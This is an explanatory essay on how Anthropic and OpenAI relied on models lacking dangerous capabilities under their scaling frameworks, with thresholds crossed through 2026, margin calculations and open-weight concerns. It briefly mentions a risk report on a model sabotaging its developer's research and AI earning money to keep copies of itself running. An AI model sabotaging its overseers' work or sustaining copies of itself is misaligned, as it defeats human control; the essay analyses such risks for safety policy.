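Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong and fairly practical, since developers could already run most of the tests. They rate its scalability as weak. An AI system that could do half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will need other arguments, so researchers should develop those arguments in advance.

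### Lighter rules below a threshold

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promised stronger safeguards for models that reached them. They could release models below the thresholds with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models far enough below it needed only AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections, which included training against harmful behaviour, automated detection of misuse and security against opportunistic thieves. Models above it needed ASL-3 protections, which included much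 better security for the model weights and safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

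These rules don't depend on why a model falls short of a threshold. Most of the gaps they relied on were presumably accidental. The companies were trying to improve their models at science and programming, and the models weren't yet good enough to be dangerous.

### How long inability lasted

In biology, the companies relied on their models' inability for about 20 months after they published their first frameworks. In hacking, OpenAI did so for just over two years.

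| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's weapons threshold | Couldn't rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but close enough to act |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, hacking | Couldn't rule it out |
| August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI's Critical, hacking | Couldn't rule it out |
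| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, hacking | The model meets it |

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be below the weapons threshold. When it launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if it didn't.

ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, but it could also do long web research and operate a browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), outside testers from SecureBio found it about as good as o3 on biology tasks that didn't require combining many sources, and better on those that did. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is a small sample, but it suggests that tools helped close the gap. OpenAI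 also reasoned that several minor gains could together move a model over the threshold.

In hacking, OpenAI expected the gap to close. It had placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High but expected models to cross that threshold soon. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it acknowledged that it was treating the model as High, again without definitive evidence. A model crossed the next threshold about seven months later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra could.

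### What "cannot rule it out" changes

A company can wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before it adds safeguards, or it can add them unless it has evidence that the model is safe. These rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company's tests leave a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the first rule the company adds nothing, while under the second it adds safeguards that will turn out to be unnecessary in seven such cases out of ten. Adding unnecessary safeguards is usually the better mistake, because the company can remove them later but can't undo an attack.

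Anthropic had written the second rule into its policy, so if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI's framework restricts the deployment of models that "reach" High, and the company described its decision on ChatGPT agent as precautionary. NTI's *Risky Business* praised that decision as an example for other developers.

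Incidental gaps are much harder to rely on when developers must show that a model is safe. A vague or badly elicited test result no longer helps the developer, because doubt about the gap is itself a reason to add safeguards. A developer can also lose its case that a model lacks a dangerous capability long before anyone shows that the model has it. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models posed little biological risk, but its quick tests weren't strong evidence of high risk either (Anthropic, 2026). Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

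This uncertainty also made it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments, but found that "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking anyone else to bear the expense.

### The frameworks in late 2026

By late 2026, both companies were defending their most capable models mainly by pointing to safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the broad release of GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level with stronger protections. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version built to find and exploit flaws, was released only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now writes safety cases and combines several layers of protection, and that it held back another model,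 GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports in which it considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together. It also now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability lasted longest for AI research. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. The current policy instead sets the threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk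 from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, it had published an assessment that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold, so it had stopped relying on the gap before it was sure the gap had closed.

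### Five conditions for temporary reliance

The inability argument and the companies' experience with it suggest that a developer can reasonably rely on a gap for a while under five conditions.

Any reliance on a gap should have an end date. Clymer and colleagues tie a safety case to a deployment window, and a developer that wants to extend the window has to make the case again, much as a nuclear plant has to renew its licence. OpenAI partly did this when it forecast that models would soon cross the High threshold for hacking, but it gave no date.

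The developer also has to repeat the tests, and a fixed schedule isn't enough because a new model can arrive between tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute (a measure that also counts better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

Between tests, the model needs a margin below the threshold. The margin has to cover both what the testers missed and what users might gain before the developer can respond:

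measured score + monthly gain × months until the developer can respond + allowance for missed ability < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test and a model scores 35. Suppose also that better tools and prompts add 2 points a month, the next test is six months away, and the testers allow 10 points for ability they failed to elicit. The total is 35 + 12 + 10 = 57, so the model passes because it stays below the threshold. If the next test is delayed by two months, the total rises to 61 and the model fails.

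Real margins are harder to calculate. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough for a sixfold scale-up, but in 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to show that this buffer existed, and that it had no confident way to predict such buffers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the workarounds they reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single new technique could use up most of that buffer. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, which a model should start to pass well before it can do the task itself.

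The developer should build and test a replacement safeguard before the gap closes, because a safeguard that is only planned won't protect against misuse when a test shows that the model has gained the missing capability.

Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the model, which requires keeping the weights secure. But the lighter standard for weak models also allows lighter security. Under ASL-2, Anthropic aimed to stop most opportunistic thieves, but not a well-organised group. A group that stole the weights could keep trying to close the gap after the company had withdrawn the model. A developer that relies on a gap therefore needs better security than the model's present abilities seem to justify.

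### Closed services and open weights

A closed service can meet all five conditions. The developer can test the model on schedule, watch how customers use it, switch on a filter when the margin gets too small, and shut the model down if the filter fails. But it might not do these things, because it usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and loses money if it shuts the model down. Outside reviews such as METR's help because they can show that a company may have been late to notice that its model had crossed the threshold.

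An open-weight release can't meet the conditions that depend on acting later. The developer can set an expiry date and keep testing, but can't recall the model once people have downloaded it. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement in tools and fine-tuning for as long as people might use the model. In the example above, the model has 15 points left after the allowance for missed ability. If better techniques add 1 point a month, that margin lasts 15 months.

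Relying on a gap can still be reasonable for an open-weight model that is very far from dangerous. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although even for that model they find it difficult to rule out later modifications. For a model close to a threshold, the developer needs evidence that the capability would be hard to restore or that the release adds little to what people can already download, and an incidental gap is not evidence of either.

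### Does relying on a gap delay its replacement?

While a model seems too weak to be dangerous, work on safeguards competes with work on products, and nobody can point to an attack that the safeguards would have stopped. When the gap closes, the company has to either hold the model back or release it with inadequate protection. On this view, it is a mistake to rely on a gap even carefully and temporarily, because doing so removes the pressure to prepare.

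Anthropic's higher safety levels support this objection. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to specify them once it knew more about such models. Before reaching those levels, it restructured the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. OpenAI kept to its framework with Astra, but had to delay parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

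However, a gap with a defined end seems to have sped up work on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided to start implementing them even though Sonnet 3.7, its latest model at the time, didn't need them. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters, because staff knew a model above the threshold couldn't launch without them. OpenAI likewise set out its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, a month before it needed them.

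The difference is probably how well the companies understood the replacement and whether they could afford it. Anthropic had specified ASL-3 in detail and could build it alone at reasonable cost. Its higher levels might have required security against the most capable governments, which a RAND report described as "currently not possible". A deadline helps when engineers know what to build. If they don't, a developer relying on a gap needs to decide in advance whether to hold back the next model, because that decision gets harder once the model exists and competitors are close behind.
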